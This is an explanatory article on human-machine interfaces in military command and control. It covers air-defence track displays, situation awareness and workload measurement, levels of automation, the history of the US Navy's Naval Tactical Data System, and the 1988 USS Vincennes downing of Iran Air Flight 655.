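# Human-Machine Interfaces in Military Command and Control, from Hand Plotting to Autonomous Swarms

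## What a command interface does and what it asks of its operators

Command and control (C2) is the work of deciding what military forces should do, telling them, and following what happens. Commanders can rarely see their own forces or the enemy's directly, so they work through an interface, the displays, controls and procedures that let a person read a system's state and direct it. Eighty years ago the interface was a plotting table and a telephone. Today it is usually a digital map shared by several headquarters, along with radio and text chat. The operator is the person using the interface, who may be driving one machine or supervising many. Software now does much of the work between collecting sensor data and issuing an order, and most disputes about command interfaces concern what the operator can still see, do and stop.

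### One aircraft, from radar return to result

Suppose an unknown aircraft is flying towards a defended coast, and an operator at an air-defence console has to deal with it. Many of the screen features described below come from the *Battle Management Command and Control (BMC2) Human Machine Interface (HMI) Design Guide*, which Nelson and Bolla (2005) wrote for the US Air Force, using the consoles of its AWACS radar aircraft as the baseline. Their advice is based on interviews with operators and general usability rules, not on experiments comparing screens, so it is better evidence of what operators need than of how much any feature helps.

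Each sweep of the radar yields at most a point, the bearing and range at which something reflected the beam. Software joins successive points into a track, which records one detected object's position, movement and presumed identity. It can make mistakes, such as swapping the tracks of two aircraft that cross or starting a new track for a flock of birds. The screen therefore has to let the operator start a track, merge two, or drop one, as well as show each track's symbol, heading and speed. Selecting a track, or "hooking" it, brings up its details. Nelson and Bolla want the most-used details to appear beside the symbol when the cursor passes over it, because a separate table makes operators look back and forth between the object and its data.

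The next step is identification. The main electronic aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a radio sends a coded question and a transponder on the aircraft answers. An answer can establish that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer proves little, because a friend with a broken transponder looks the same as an enemy. Operators also weigh the flight plan, the route, the speed and any radar the aircraft is using, and modern software combines these into a proposed identity. Nelson and Bolla hold that an operator must be able to get quickly from the proposed identity to the evidence for it, and they urge designers to test this function with users before fielding it. They also give special symbols to the transponder codes 7500, 7600 and 7700, which pilots use to signal a hijacking, a failed radio and an emergency, respectively. The wording of alerts matters too, and one of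 their bad examples is "Track 8 Problem Type 34", which an operator would have to decode before acting on it.

To decide, the operator or a commander needs to know how far the aircraft is from the coast and from the nearest fighters, and both distances change as everything moves. The guide's solution is a line that the operator draws between any two objects and the software keeps up to date. The decision also depends on things that a map shows badly, such as the rules of engagement and whether the fighters have fuel. If the decision is to intercept, the order goes out by voice or data link, and the interface must make plain whom the operator is talking to and whether the channel is secure.

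Then somebody has to check the result. The fighters' tracks should turn. A pilot should report what the aircraft is, and the operator should be able to enter that report so the track is labeled correctly from then on. If the unknown track vanishes, the aircraft may have crashed, landed or dropped below radar coverage, and the operator has to find out which.

Operators usually see the same tracks as other people on a common operating picture, a shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain. If one operator mistakenly labels a track "hostile", the label can reach everyone using the display within seconds. This seems to be part of why Nelson and Bolla, who otherwise like customisable screens, would let only authorised people change colours and symbol sets.

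### Situational awareness

An operator can have all of this on the screen and still not know what is going on. Psychologists call this knowledge situational awareness. The most widely used model of it comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who developed it in the 1980s, largely from work on fighter aircraft. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) explains the model for people who test military equipment. Its three levels are perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

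In the case of the unknown aircraft, the operator at level 1 perceives a track 80 nautical miles from the coast, flying at 480 knots, descending, with no transponder reply. At level 2 the operator understands that no flight plan matches the track, that no airline route runs there, and that the aircraft's course leads to a naval base. At level 3 the operator projects what will happen next. An aircraft at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so it will cross the coast in ten minutes. If the fighters need seven minutes to get there, the commander has three minutes to decide. A display that computes the three minutes gives the operator the level 3 projection directly. If it shows only range and speed, the operator has to do the arithmetic and may be talking on the radio at the same time.

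An operator can succeed at one level of awareness and fail at another. A novice may perceive the same symbols as an expert without understanding them. Experts comprehend faster, but they can miss what contradicts their expectations. Green and colleagues give the example of an air traffic controller who does not notice that an aircraft's type differs from the one on its flight strip. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee it, so a tester cannot infer from a successful mission that the operator was well informed. The most dangerous operator is probably one who is confident in a wrong picture, since someone who knows the picture is poor will at least look again.

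The standard way to measure situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The operator works in a simulator, which freezes at a random moment and blanks its screens. The tester then asks questions tied to the three levels, such as where the unknown track is, whether it threatens the base, and which aircraft will cross the coast first. The score is the share of answers that are correct according to the simulator's data. A rival method, SPAM, leaves the screens running. The operator sees that a question is waiting and accepts it in a quiet moment, and the score is the time taken to answer correctly. Green and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which both methods were reliable and predicted performance about equally well.

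Military testers seldom measure situational awareness with direct questions, because a live exercise with real units is hard to pause and good questions require a long prior analysis of what each operator is trying to achieve. They mostly hand out questionnaires after the mission. The best-known of these, SART, predicts performance only weakly and does not predict scores on direct questions. MARS, a questionnaire made for infantry, does not predict overall mission performance. The problem is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. When a programme office announces that a new command system improves situational awareness, the first question is whether testers measured what operators knew or only asked them to rate their own awareness.

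Green and colleagues suggest scoring the reports that units already send in answer to the commander's priority questions, but stress that nobody has validated the idea. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, looked for a measure that doesn't require freezing the task. They recorded electrical brain activity from 29 people and an optical measure of blood oxygen in the brain from 24 during a complex task. The literature on measurement is now so large that *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier systematic reviews.

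### Workload

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's attention and effort, relative to what the person can give. It is different from awareness. An operator with a well-designed display may understand a situation with little effort, while another may work hard and still misread the situation. But awareness falls at very high workload, because the operator can attend to only part of the available information.

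The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and performance (where a high number means doing badly). The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins is its weight, and the overall score is

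workload = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15.

Say our operator rates mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 90 (weight 4), effort 70 (weight 3), performance 40 (weight 2), frustration 50 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted ratings add up to 1,100, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 73. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 57, because it counts the physical demand of sitting in a chair as much as the time pressure. Many researchers use the plain average anyway because it saves the 15 comparisons, so scores from two studies may not be comparable. Like every questionnaire filled in afterwards, the TLX is also limited by what people remember.

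### From operating to supervising

One way to cut workload is to give part of the job to a machine. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it, and intervenes when needed. Much of the early thinking came from undersea work, where divers were reaching their limits and nobody could yet build a robot that worked on its own. In an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The arm would grip, turn, and pull, then repeat these steps if the pull met resistance. The operator could then run the whole routine with one button and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

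Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale for dividing such work between person and computer. The table paraphrases the version of the scale in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and adds the unknown aircraft as an illustration.

| Level | The computer's part | With the unknown aircraft |
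|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out a response alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every fighter and missile battery |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists the three best placed |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends one pair of fighters |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The order goes out when the operator presses "accept" |
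| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | The order goes out in 30 seconds unless the operator cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The operator sees that the fighters have their orders |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator has to look up what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The operator may or may not get a message |
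| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | The operator has no part |

A single level of automation describes a command system poorly, because software may do nearly all of one job and none of another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. An air-defence console might build tracks without human help, propose identities that the operator can overrule, offer no advice on whether to shoot, and guide the missile automatically once someone has fired it. They propose that designers choose the levels by asking first how each setting affects the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

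Researchers disagree about how well such models can predict what will happen at a real console. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance there. That evidence suggests the levels are more useful for describing who does what than for choosing the best design.

The vocabulary clarifies one military distinction. At level 5 the operator is *in the loop* and must approve each action, while at level 6 the operator is *on the loop* and the system acts unless somebody stops it. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a dead radio, because a level 5 system then holds fire and a level 6 system launches. Holding fire is the safe default if the unknown aircraft is an airliner, but launching may be safer if it is an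 incoming missile with twenty seconds to run. Neither term indicates how much the operator understands. An operator who approves a recommendation every few seconds without reading it is still formally in the loop, which is one reason governments argue about "meaningful human control" as a separate standard.

Supervisors also need different screens. Smallman and Cook (2013), in *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, argue that military C2 was moving from operation to supervision while keeping displays made for operation. A live map shows only the present, so its users must remember the past and work out the trend for themselves. In experiments Smallman and Cook review, people monitoring naval airspace on a live display were poor at spotting relevant changes after an interruption. An instant-replay tool made them worse. A display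 of changes picked out by software worked far better, although the participants underrated its usefulness. Drone crews interviewed by Smallman and Cook had found their own remedies, such as circling key readings on the screen and writing down starting values for later comparison. Smallman and Cook had a product to promote, a trend symbol with a patent pending, but they concede that a supervisor who watches a few chosen indicators may be late to notice trouble those indicators do not cover.

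### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument against assuming that supervision is the easier job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that consists essentially of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

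Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires a feel for what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it, but a supervisor who must act at once doesn't have that time. Supervisors also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the task is harder than the one they used to practise every day as operators. The first supervisors of a new system can at least draw on their old manual skills, which their successors never acquired.

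Watching an automated system is no easier, since experiments cited by Bainbridge show that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, because the computer is there to weigh more factors faster than a person can. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and if the task was automated because human judgment is not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgment can be trusted. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

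This argument draws on other people's studies, most of them about refineries and cockpits, and does not show how large the effects are in a command post. Some direct evidence is consistent with it. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Three decades on, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) thought the ironies worth checking against newer technology in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*.

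There are also arguments for automation, some of them in Bainbridge's own paper. The half-hour limit applies to people keeping watch with or without automation. Someone who cannot supervise a quiet radar screen at four in the morning could not search it by hand at that hour either, and software does not get tired. Automation can also free attention for the part of the job that needs a person. Bainbridge reports a study in which pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, apparently because they no longer had to fly as well, though the same pilots planned less in abnormal weather. In another study, people controlled a single simple task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Automation seems to help when the workload is high. It can also add work, as in a study where the operators still made every decision themselves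 and had to check the computer as well.

Time matters as much as load. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Armed forces facing an enemy missile do not have that last option. The case for automation is therefore strongest where a person has no time to think, which is also where a person is least likely to catch the machine's mistake. More automation can also let one person take on more vehicles, up to a limit that depends heavily on how often the vehicles need help.

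A supervisor who cannot check everything will come to rely on the machine, and often rightly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on it too much, either by accepting its output without enough checking or by missing what it fails to report. With the unknown aircraft, an operator might accept a "hostile" label without opening the evidence under it, or overlook a real attacker because no alert sounded. Deferring to the software is sensible if it identifies aircraft correctly more often than the operator does, and second-guessing it every time would also lead to deaths. When a recommendation is correct, an operator who checked it and one who merely clicked on it leave the same record. Their records differ only when the machine is wrong, so researchers can plant wrong answers in a simulator to tell the two apart. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate of a working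 system to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

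## From hand plotting to computer consoles: the Naval Tactical Data System

Until the late 1950s people made tracks by hand. A radar operator read out the position of an echo, someone else marked it on a map or a board, and an officer used the marks to decide what to do. This method worked against a few slow formations but failed against many fast ones. In the early 1960s the US Navy replaced it with the Naval Tactical Data System, which put officers in front of computer consoles and started an early argument about whether a commander should take advice from a machine.

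### Plotting by hand

The Royal Air Force ran the best-known manual system in the summer of 1940. Radar stations on the English coast telephoned the position and estimated size of each formation to a filter room at Bentley Priory, north-west of London, where plotters laid counters on a large map. Two stations often reported the same aircraft in slightly different places, so filter officers had to judge whether the counters stood for one formation or two. Tellers then read the filtered track over the telephone to operations rooms, where other plotters pushed markers across a table while the controller watched from above. Plotters matched their counters to the coloured five-minute segments on the wall clock so the controller could see roughly how old each position was. This mattered because a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 17 miles in five minutes. The system was still quick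 enough for squadrons to wait on the ground until a raid was coming instead of burning fuel on constant patrols.

Warships had to do the same work in one dark room on a moving platform. The first American radar rooms of the war had no plotting tables and no map-like radar scopes, according to an account published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, and no space for them either. They grew into the combat information centre (CIC), whose routine in the early 1950s Boslaugh, in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, describes in detail. David Boslaugh is a retired US Navy captain who worked in the office that developed the replacement, and he wrote its history for ETHW, an online encyclopedia of engineering history. He is plainly on the system's side, though he records its failures at length. The manual routine went like this:

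1. A radar operator picks an echo off the scope and calls out its range and bearing over a headset.
2. A plotter marks the point, then marks another after a later sweep of the radar.
3. From the distance and time between the points, the team works out the aircraft's course and speed, allowing for the ship's own movement. The plotter writes these beside the track, with a track number, the height if anyone knows it, and whether the aircraft is friendly, hostile or unknown.
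4. A sailor reads the track over voice radio to the other ships, each of which watches one wedge of the sky.
5. Sailors standing behind a sheet of edge-lit clear plastic copy all the ships' tracks onto it in yellow grease pencil. They write backwards, so that the officers on the other side can read it.
6. An officer reads the board, picks the most dangerous aircraft and assigns guns or fighters to it.

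The Australian navy still plotted by hand in 1970, and its experienced operators called out twelve positions a minute, according to an Australian account that Boslaugh quotes. At that rate, an operator tracking twelve aircraft could update each position once a minute, in which time a jet at 500 knots flies more than eight nautical miles. With 24 aircraft, the jet would fly almost 17 nautical miles between updates, and reporting its position to the other ships by voice takes more time.

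In a 1948 exercise, the Royal Navy sent jets against its own task forces from several directions at once. The defenders could accurately plot about 12 raids (a raid might be one aircraft or many) and assign weapons to them, but beyond 20 their organisation broke down. Larger or more experienced crews did no better, probably because every extra track added another message to the same radio circuits and another line to a board that one officer had to read. The US Navy ran similar exercises in 1950 and kept the results secret. Its ships failed to record a quarter of the attackers, and officers assigned a weapon to only about three-quarters of the rest, so about 44% of the attackers would have reached the centre of the fleet without anyone engaging them.

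In *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System*, written for a National Academy of Sciences committee, Graf (1964) identified the same problem. The radars supplied plenty of data, but crews working by pencil and voice could not turn it into a meaningful picture in time to act.

### SAGE, and why it could not go to sea

The US Air Force was already building a computerised air-defence system on land. SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), whose first centre opened in 1958, fed radar data over telephone lines into a very large computer, which drew the tracks on rows of consoles. To select a track, the operator pointed a light gun at it and pulled the trigger. The computer drew the symbols one after another, so when the light sensor in the gun registered a flash, the computer could tell which symbol it had been drawing at that instant. The operator then pressed buttons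 to identify the aircraft or send a fighter after it, without anyone having to read out a position or write it down.

Commander Irvin McNally, a Navy radar engineer, toured SAGE sites in the mid-1950s during a study of continental air defence. According to Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, McNally concluded that a computer as large as SAGE's would need a special command ship, which the enemy would attack first and whose loss would leave the rest of the fleet blind. Graf reports that a University of Illinois project had proposed such a "master ship" and that the Navy rejected it. McNally instead proposed putting a transistor computer about the size of a big refrigerator in every large warship. Jerrold Zacharias, a scientist who had spent years on SAGE, read the proposal and told McNally that one of them was wrong.

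The Navy approved the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) in April 1956. Seymour Cray, later famous for supercomputers, did the initial computer design in 1957, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*. Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System* reports that two of the redesigned computers that went to sea did about as much processing as one computer in SAGE, the Air Force counterpart. The two Navy computers together drew 5,000 watts, while the SAGE computer drew 1.5 million watts and occupied 20,000 square feet.

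### What the console showed

The Navy could not use SAGE's displays either. The displays' picture tubes formed symbols with a thin stencil inside the glass, and tests showed that the stencil would not survive the shock and vibration of a ship. Hughes Aircraft built a desk-style console instead, according to Boslaugh's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*. Hughes fitted the prototypes with cigarette lighters because a match struck in a dark CIC might dazzle the operator.

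The screen showed live radar echoes with computer-drawn symbols on top. A circle meant friendly, a square unidentified and a diamond hostile. The upper half of a symbol stood for an aircraft, the lower half for a submarine, and the whole symbol for a surface ship. A line from the symbol pointed in the direction of travel, and its length indicated speed. When an operator selected a track, a small readout beside the screen showed details such as altitude. Because the echo stayed visible, an operator could see when a symbol had drifted away from it, which had not been possible on a grease-pencil board.

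Engineers at the Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego compared light pens, joysticks and track balls as pointing devices and chose the track ball as the best compromise between speed and accuracy. A Canadian naval system had used one in trials in 1953. When an unknown aircraft appeared as an echo with no symbol, the tracking operator rolled the ball until a small circle with a dot in it sat over the echo, then entered the position. The computer stored the position and drew a symbol there. The operator marked the echo again after it had moved on a later sweep, and the computer calculated course and speed from successive marks. A second operator at another console determined the aircraft's identity, and a third used a height-finding radar to enter its altitude.

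A busy operator might mark an echo many seconds after it appeared on the radar screen, which would distort the speed calculation. If an aircraft flies eight nautical miles in the 60 seconds between two echoes, its speed is 480 knots. But if the operator marked the first echo at once and the second 15 seconds late, a computer that timed the marks would calculate eight miles in 75 seconds, or 384 knots. The designers avoided this error by feeding the antenna's direction to the computer continuously. The computer could then work out from the marked echo's bearing when the beam had swept past it, and use that time to calculate the speed.

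The marks also scattered a little, so the program had to fit a smooth path through them. People do this easily by eye, but it was one of the hardest parts of the display software to program, because the first marks of an aircraft's turn look like scatter from an operator's unsteady hand.

An operator had to notice each aircraft's echo and keep marking it, because the project officers judged that automatic detection was too immature and needed too much memory. In sustained work, one operator could accurately follow about five tracks.

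### Sharing tracks between ships

A radio link between the ships' computers replaced the voice reports. The Navy called it the A Link, and it later became NATO's Link 11. McNally and Edward Svendsen, the officer who planned the system with him and then ran the project, estimated that a mass attack would generate about 1,500 words of traffic a minute, about ten times the speed of normal speech.

One ship controlled the network. It assigned each of the others a block of track numbers, and the ships took turns transmitting on a shared frequency. Several ships often tracked the same aircraft, and sending every version would have wasted the link's capacity. The programmers therefore gave each track a quality score, based mainly on how many recent radar sweeps an operator had marked. A ship sent out a track only if no other ship had reported it or if its own score was higher. If a frigate's operator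 had marked an aircraft on nine of the last ten sweeps and a carrier's operator on four, the whole force saw the frigate's version. The score was a sensible guide to an aircraft's position, but it did not show whether the aircraft had been identified correctly, because an operator could regularly update a track under the wrong identity.

Smaller ships without the computer received the tracks as teletype messages and plotted them by hand. According to ETHW's *Legacy of NTDS*, ships of six navies could eventually share targets this way even when their crews spoke different languages.

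### Advice from a computer

The most disputed part of NTDS was a program for threat evaluation and weapons assignment. For each hostile or unidentified aircraft, it calculated how close the aircraft would come to the defended ships, and when. It then ranked the threats, also considering speed, altitude, the number of aircraft and any weapons they were known to carry. An attacker 60 miles out and heading straight for the carrier at 480 knots would arrive in seven and a half minutes, and would presumably rank above a slower aircraft only 30 miles away whose course would take it well clear.

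The program next checked which ships and fighters could reach the attacker before it released its weapons, and recommended one of them. The weapons coordinator, the officer at that console, could accept the recommendation, ask for trial intercepts by other ships or fighters, or assign extra weapons. After the officer decided, a line joining weapon and target appeared on the screens of every ship in the network, so that two ships would not waste missiles on the same aircraft. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this was about level 4, where the computer suggests one option and a person chooses. Guiding a fighter could be far more automatic, since the pilot could let the data link steer the autopilot until the crew had the target in sight.

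No part of NTDS could fire a weapon on its own. In the first ships, the missile crews had separate consoles. Boslaugh explains in *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* that when designers later merged the two systems, they moved the firing key to an NTDS panel still staffed by an officer or sailor.

Many officers were not reassured. In 1962 some of the men due to command new missile frigates came to the project office and said that no damned computer was going to tell them what to do, least of all fire their nuclear-tipped missiles, and that they would leave it switched off at sea. Boslaugh puts the share of senior officers opposed at 95 percent, which is surely an impression and not a count. But when the commander of the Pacific Fleet asked his four senior staff officers whether to lend a carrier for the tests, all four voted no, and he overruled them.

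Some of the opposition was about reliability. In May 1961 the Pacific Fleet staff had heard that the equipment would fail every few minutes, that NTDS ships could not work with ordinary ones, and that a breakdown would leave the CIC helpless. Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh, who managed the displays, answered that the consoles would still work as plain radar screens and that the plotting boards would stay aboard. He then told the staff that their big ships stood no chance against a massed Soviet air attack without the system, and an officer asked when they would get it.

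The objection about judgment was harder to answer. Chandler Swallow, who ran the sea trials, invited visiting officers to try the threat program. They were usually uneasy, and he came to think that the speed bothered them, since the recommendation was on the screen before they had lifted a finger from the button. He kept reminding them that it was only a recommendation, and that they could add information and have the computer try again.

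Swallow's answer was correct but incomplete. An officer who gets an instant answer sees only the answer, and has to decide whether to trust reasoning that somebody else did earlier. A committee of 13, all but two of them civilians, had done that reasoning by writing down the existing rules of air defence and adding new ones that exploited the computer's speed. The officers were right that some of their judgment was passing to other people. The Navy's headquarters staff partly conceded this when it put the centres that would maintain the programs under the fleet commanders instead of the engineers, reasoning that the programs embodied battle doctrine. The argument for accepting the change was the 1950 exercise, in which officers using their own judgment and a plastic board had missed almost half the attack.

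### Trials at sea

The Navy tested NTDS from October 1961 to April 1962 aboard the carrier *Oriskany* and the frigates *King* and *Mahan*. It worked well with a few tracks, but then the programs began to crash at least once a day, and sometimes three or four times. The computers themselves ran for an average of 1,500 hours between failures, against a target of 200. Programmers in San Diego worked through the nights on corrections, and aircraft flew the new program tapes out to *Oriskany* in the mornings. One fault, in a rarely used branch of the program, set the clock in one of the carrier's three computers to zero, which stopped all three. This happened several times in the middle of a mass air attack, and each time the officers lost the whole system at once, rather than losing track of a few aircraft at a time as a tired plotting team would.

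On some days the shared picture showed more aircraft than were in the sky. Each ship reported aircraft relative to its own estimated position, which ships in 1961 found by dead reckoning, so the error grew through the day. If a frigate was three miles from where its computer placed it, every aircraft it reported appeared three miles out of place on the other ships' screens. Operators there saw an echo with no symbol on it and correctly started a new track. The system sometimes held three tracks for one aircraft. As a remedy, the programmers had the ships measure their positions relative to one another by radar and correct their reports to match a master ship, a procedure they called gridlock.

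Supervisors were supposed to delete the tracks of aircraft that had left the area, but they missed some. These dead tracks filled the memory until the program could no longer handle them, so the testers asked for automatic deletion.

By the end, the system would run for three or four hours at a stretch. The attacks had built up to as many as 20 groups at once, about the load that had overwhelmed the Royal Navy's plotters in 1948, and Swallow reported that NTDS was never overwhelmed except when the program failed. He judged it ten times faster and more accurate than manual teams. That figure deserves some caution, because he was comparing NTDS with manual teams in earlier exercises, not with a team plotting the same attack, and both he and the admiral over him had previously worked in the office that sponsored the project. They reported the crashes openly, though, and the admiral's successor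 wrote that he would have rejected the system if the equipment had performed as badly as the programs. The Navy approved NTDS for full service in March 1963.

### Off Vietnam

Senior leaders ordered NTDS into the fleet, but its use in the Vietnam War seems to have made the fleet want it. Boslaugh's *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat* describes a station about 30 miles off North Vietnam, where a ship had to track every aircraft over 50,000 square miles and pick out any enemy fighter hiding among returning American bombers. The area held about 100 aircraft on average and sometimes more than 300. The first cruisers assigned there plotted by hand and could not keep up. USS *Chicago* arrived with NTDS on 15 June 1966 and could, and after that the Navy sent only ships with the system. *Chicago* was a converted Second World War cruiser like the ships that had failed, so a newer hull does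 not explain the difference.

Even so, a frigate could track only about 30 aircraft, because it had six tracking operators, including the supervisor, and each could handle five tracks. Five frigates and a radar aircraft sharing tracks over the link might manage 200. At busy times the operators spent so long updating the tracks of friendly aircraft that they had little attention left to search for hostile ones or for a pilot in distress.

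Captains asked for relief, and by late 1967 the frigate *Belknap* had a device that entered friendly aircraft automatically from their transponder replies. This let the operators concentrate on aircraft that did not reply. The ship's captain called the device "absolutely essential". Fully automatic radar tracking came later, in systems such as Aegis.

People still decided when to shoot, and they used more than the screen to do it. On the night of 19 July 1972, Lieutenant Ralph Muse, who was in charge of the CIC aboard USS *Biddle*, asked the ship's language specialists, who were listening to North Vietnamese radio, whether they had heard anything unusual. They told him to check the area south of Hanoi. Two fast tracks were coming straight at the ship. Muse fired two missiles before the captain could reach the room and without waiting for permission from the fleet. The leading aircraft disappeared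 from the radar.

By then the work of the CIC had changed. Sailors no longer needed to write backwards or work out every aircraft's speed on paper, although the boards stayed as a fallback. The ships now needed supervisors to clear dead tracks and operators to align each ship's picture with the others. The Navy also created a new trade, the data system technician, to keep the machines running. Army headquarters, meanwhile, went on using paper maps for decades.

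Crews now depended on assumptions in software as well. In 1972 the frigate *Sterett* was escorting ships that were shelling the North Vietnamese coast when two small surface contacts approached her at high speed. The program in her missile fire-control system treated anything rising from a surface contact as a missile, and the missile radar switched from one of the contacts to a new target in the air. Operators in the next compartment reported detecting the homing radar of a Soviet-made Styx anti-ship missile. *Sterett* fired two missiles, everything vanished from the radar, and the crew believed they were the first to shoot down one guided missile with another. Analysts later decided that the target was probably not a Styx, mainly because they believed North Vietnam had no anti-ship missiles at the time.

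## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the display experiments that followed

The Aegis system tracked aircraft automatically, so operators no longer had to mark each echo by hand. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* accurately tracked an Iranian airliner from take-off, but her crew shot it down because they believed it was a fighter descending towards them. All 290 people aboard died.

Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it. The investigators had the ship's magnetic tapes, which recorded second by second what the radar measured and which buttons most operators pressed. They could not recover the button presses of the captain and his two senior officers, so they relied on testimony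 for those three.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate *Stark*, whose captain had not fired on it. The Navy afterwards reminded its captains that they could fire without waiting to be shot at. In late June 1988 the crew of *Vincennes* learned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence staff warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and Captain Will Rogers was fighting the gunboats with the ship's guns when the airliner took off.

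Rogers sat in the ship's CIC with Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, his adviser on air threats, beside him. Rogers had moved most of the air-defence work to Lustig from the ship's regular air-defence coordinator, a less experienced officer. Lustig also had to report to the regional commander by radio. The events ran as follows, in Greenwich time:

- 06:47. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, leaves Bandar Abbas, which civil and military aircraft share. *Vincennes* detects it 47 nautical miles away as track 4474. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as local orders require for anything coming from Iran. The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable, but the flight is 27 minutes late.
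- 06:48. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, reports the same aircraft as track 4131. Aegis matches the two reports and keeps the number 4131.
- 06:49. *Vincennes* starts radioing warnings to the aircraft. Nobody ever answers.
- 06:50. The identification supervisor sees a transponder code that Iranian F-14s use and announces a possible F-14. Another operator attaches the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens. One of the ship's two guns jams, and she turns so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fall off the consoles.
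- 06:51. Lustig tells the regional commander that the ship will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away. The commander agrees but wants a warning first. A man in the CIC jumps up and says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raises a hand to show that he has heard.
- 06:52. The aircraft passes the 20-mile mark and Rogers holds his fire.
- 06:53. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relays the air picture to the senior officers, uses every gap on the voice circuit to report the aircraft closing and, as it nears, descending. Rogers decides to shoot.
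- 06:54. Rogers turns the firing key five seconds into the minute. Two missiles leave at 06:54:22, and the first hits the airliner 21 seconds later, eight miles from the ship.

### Climbing or descending

Flight 655 climbed all the way. The table sets the altitudes on the tapes beside what various members of the crew remembered.

| Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What a crew member remembered |
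|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, then descending |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| About 12 | 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet |

Some people read the altitude correctly. The air-defence coordinator remembered an altitude of about 9,000 feet for the minute when the tapes show 9,000. The man who called out "possible COMAIR" had noticed that the aircraft was climbing slowly.

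The tactical information coordinator's reports probably mattered most. They were accurate until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then began reporting a descent, and the captain made his decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the inquiry, put the reported descent at 1,000 feet per mile. At that rate, an aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away would have been at 6,000 feet by the 10-mile mark, less than half the aircraft's real altitude at that point.

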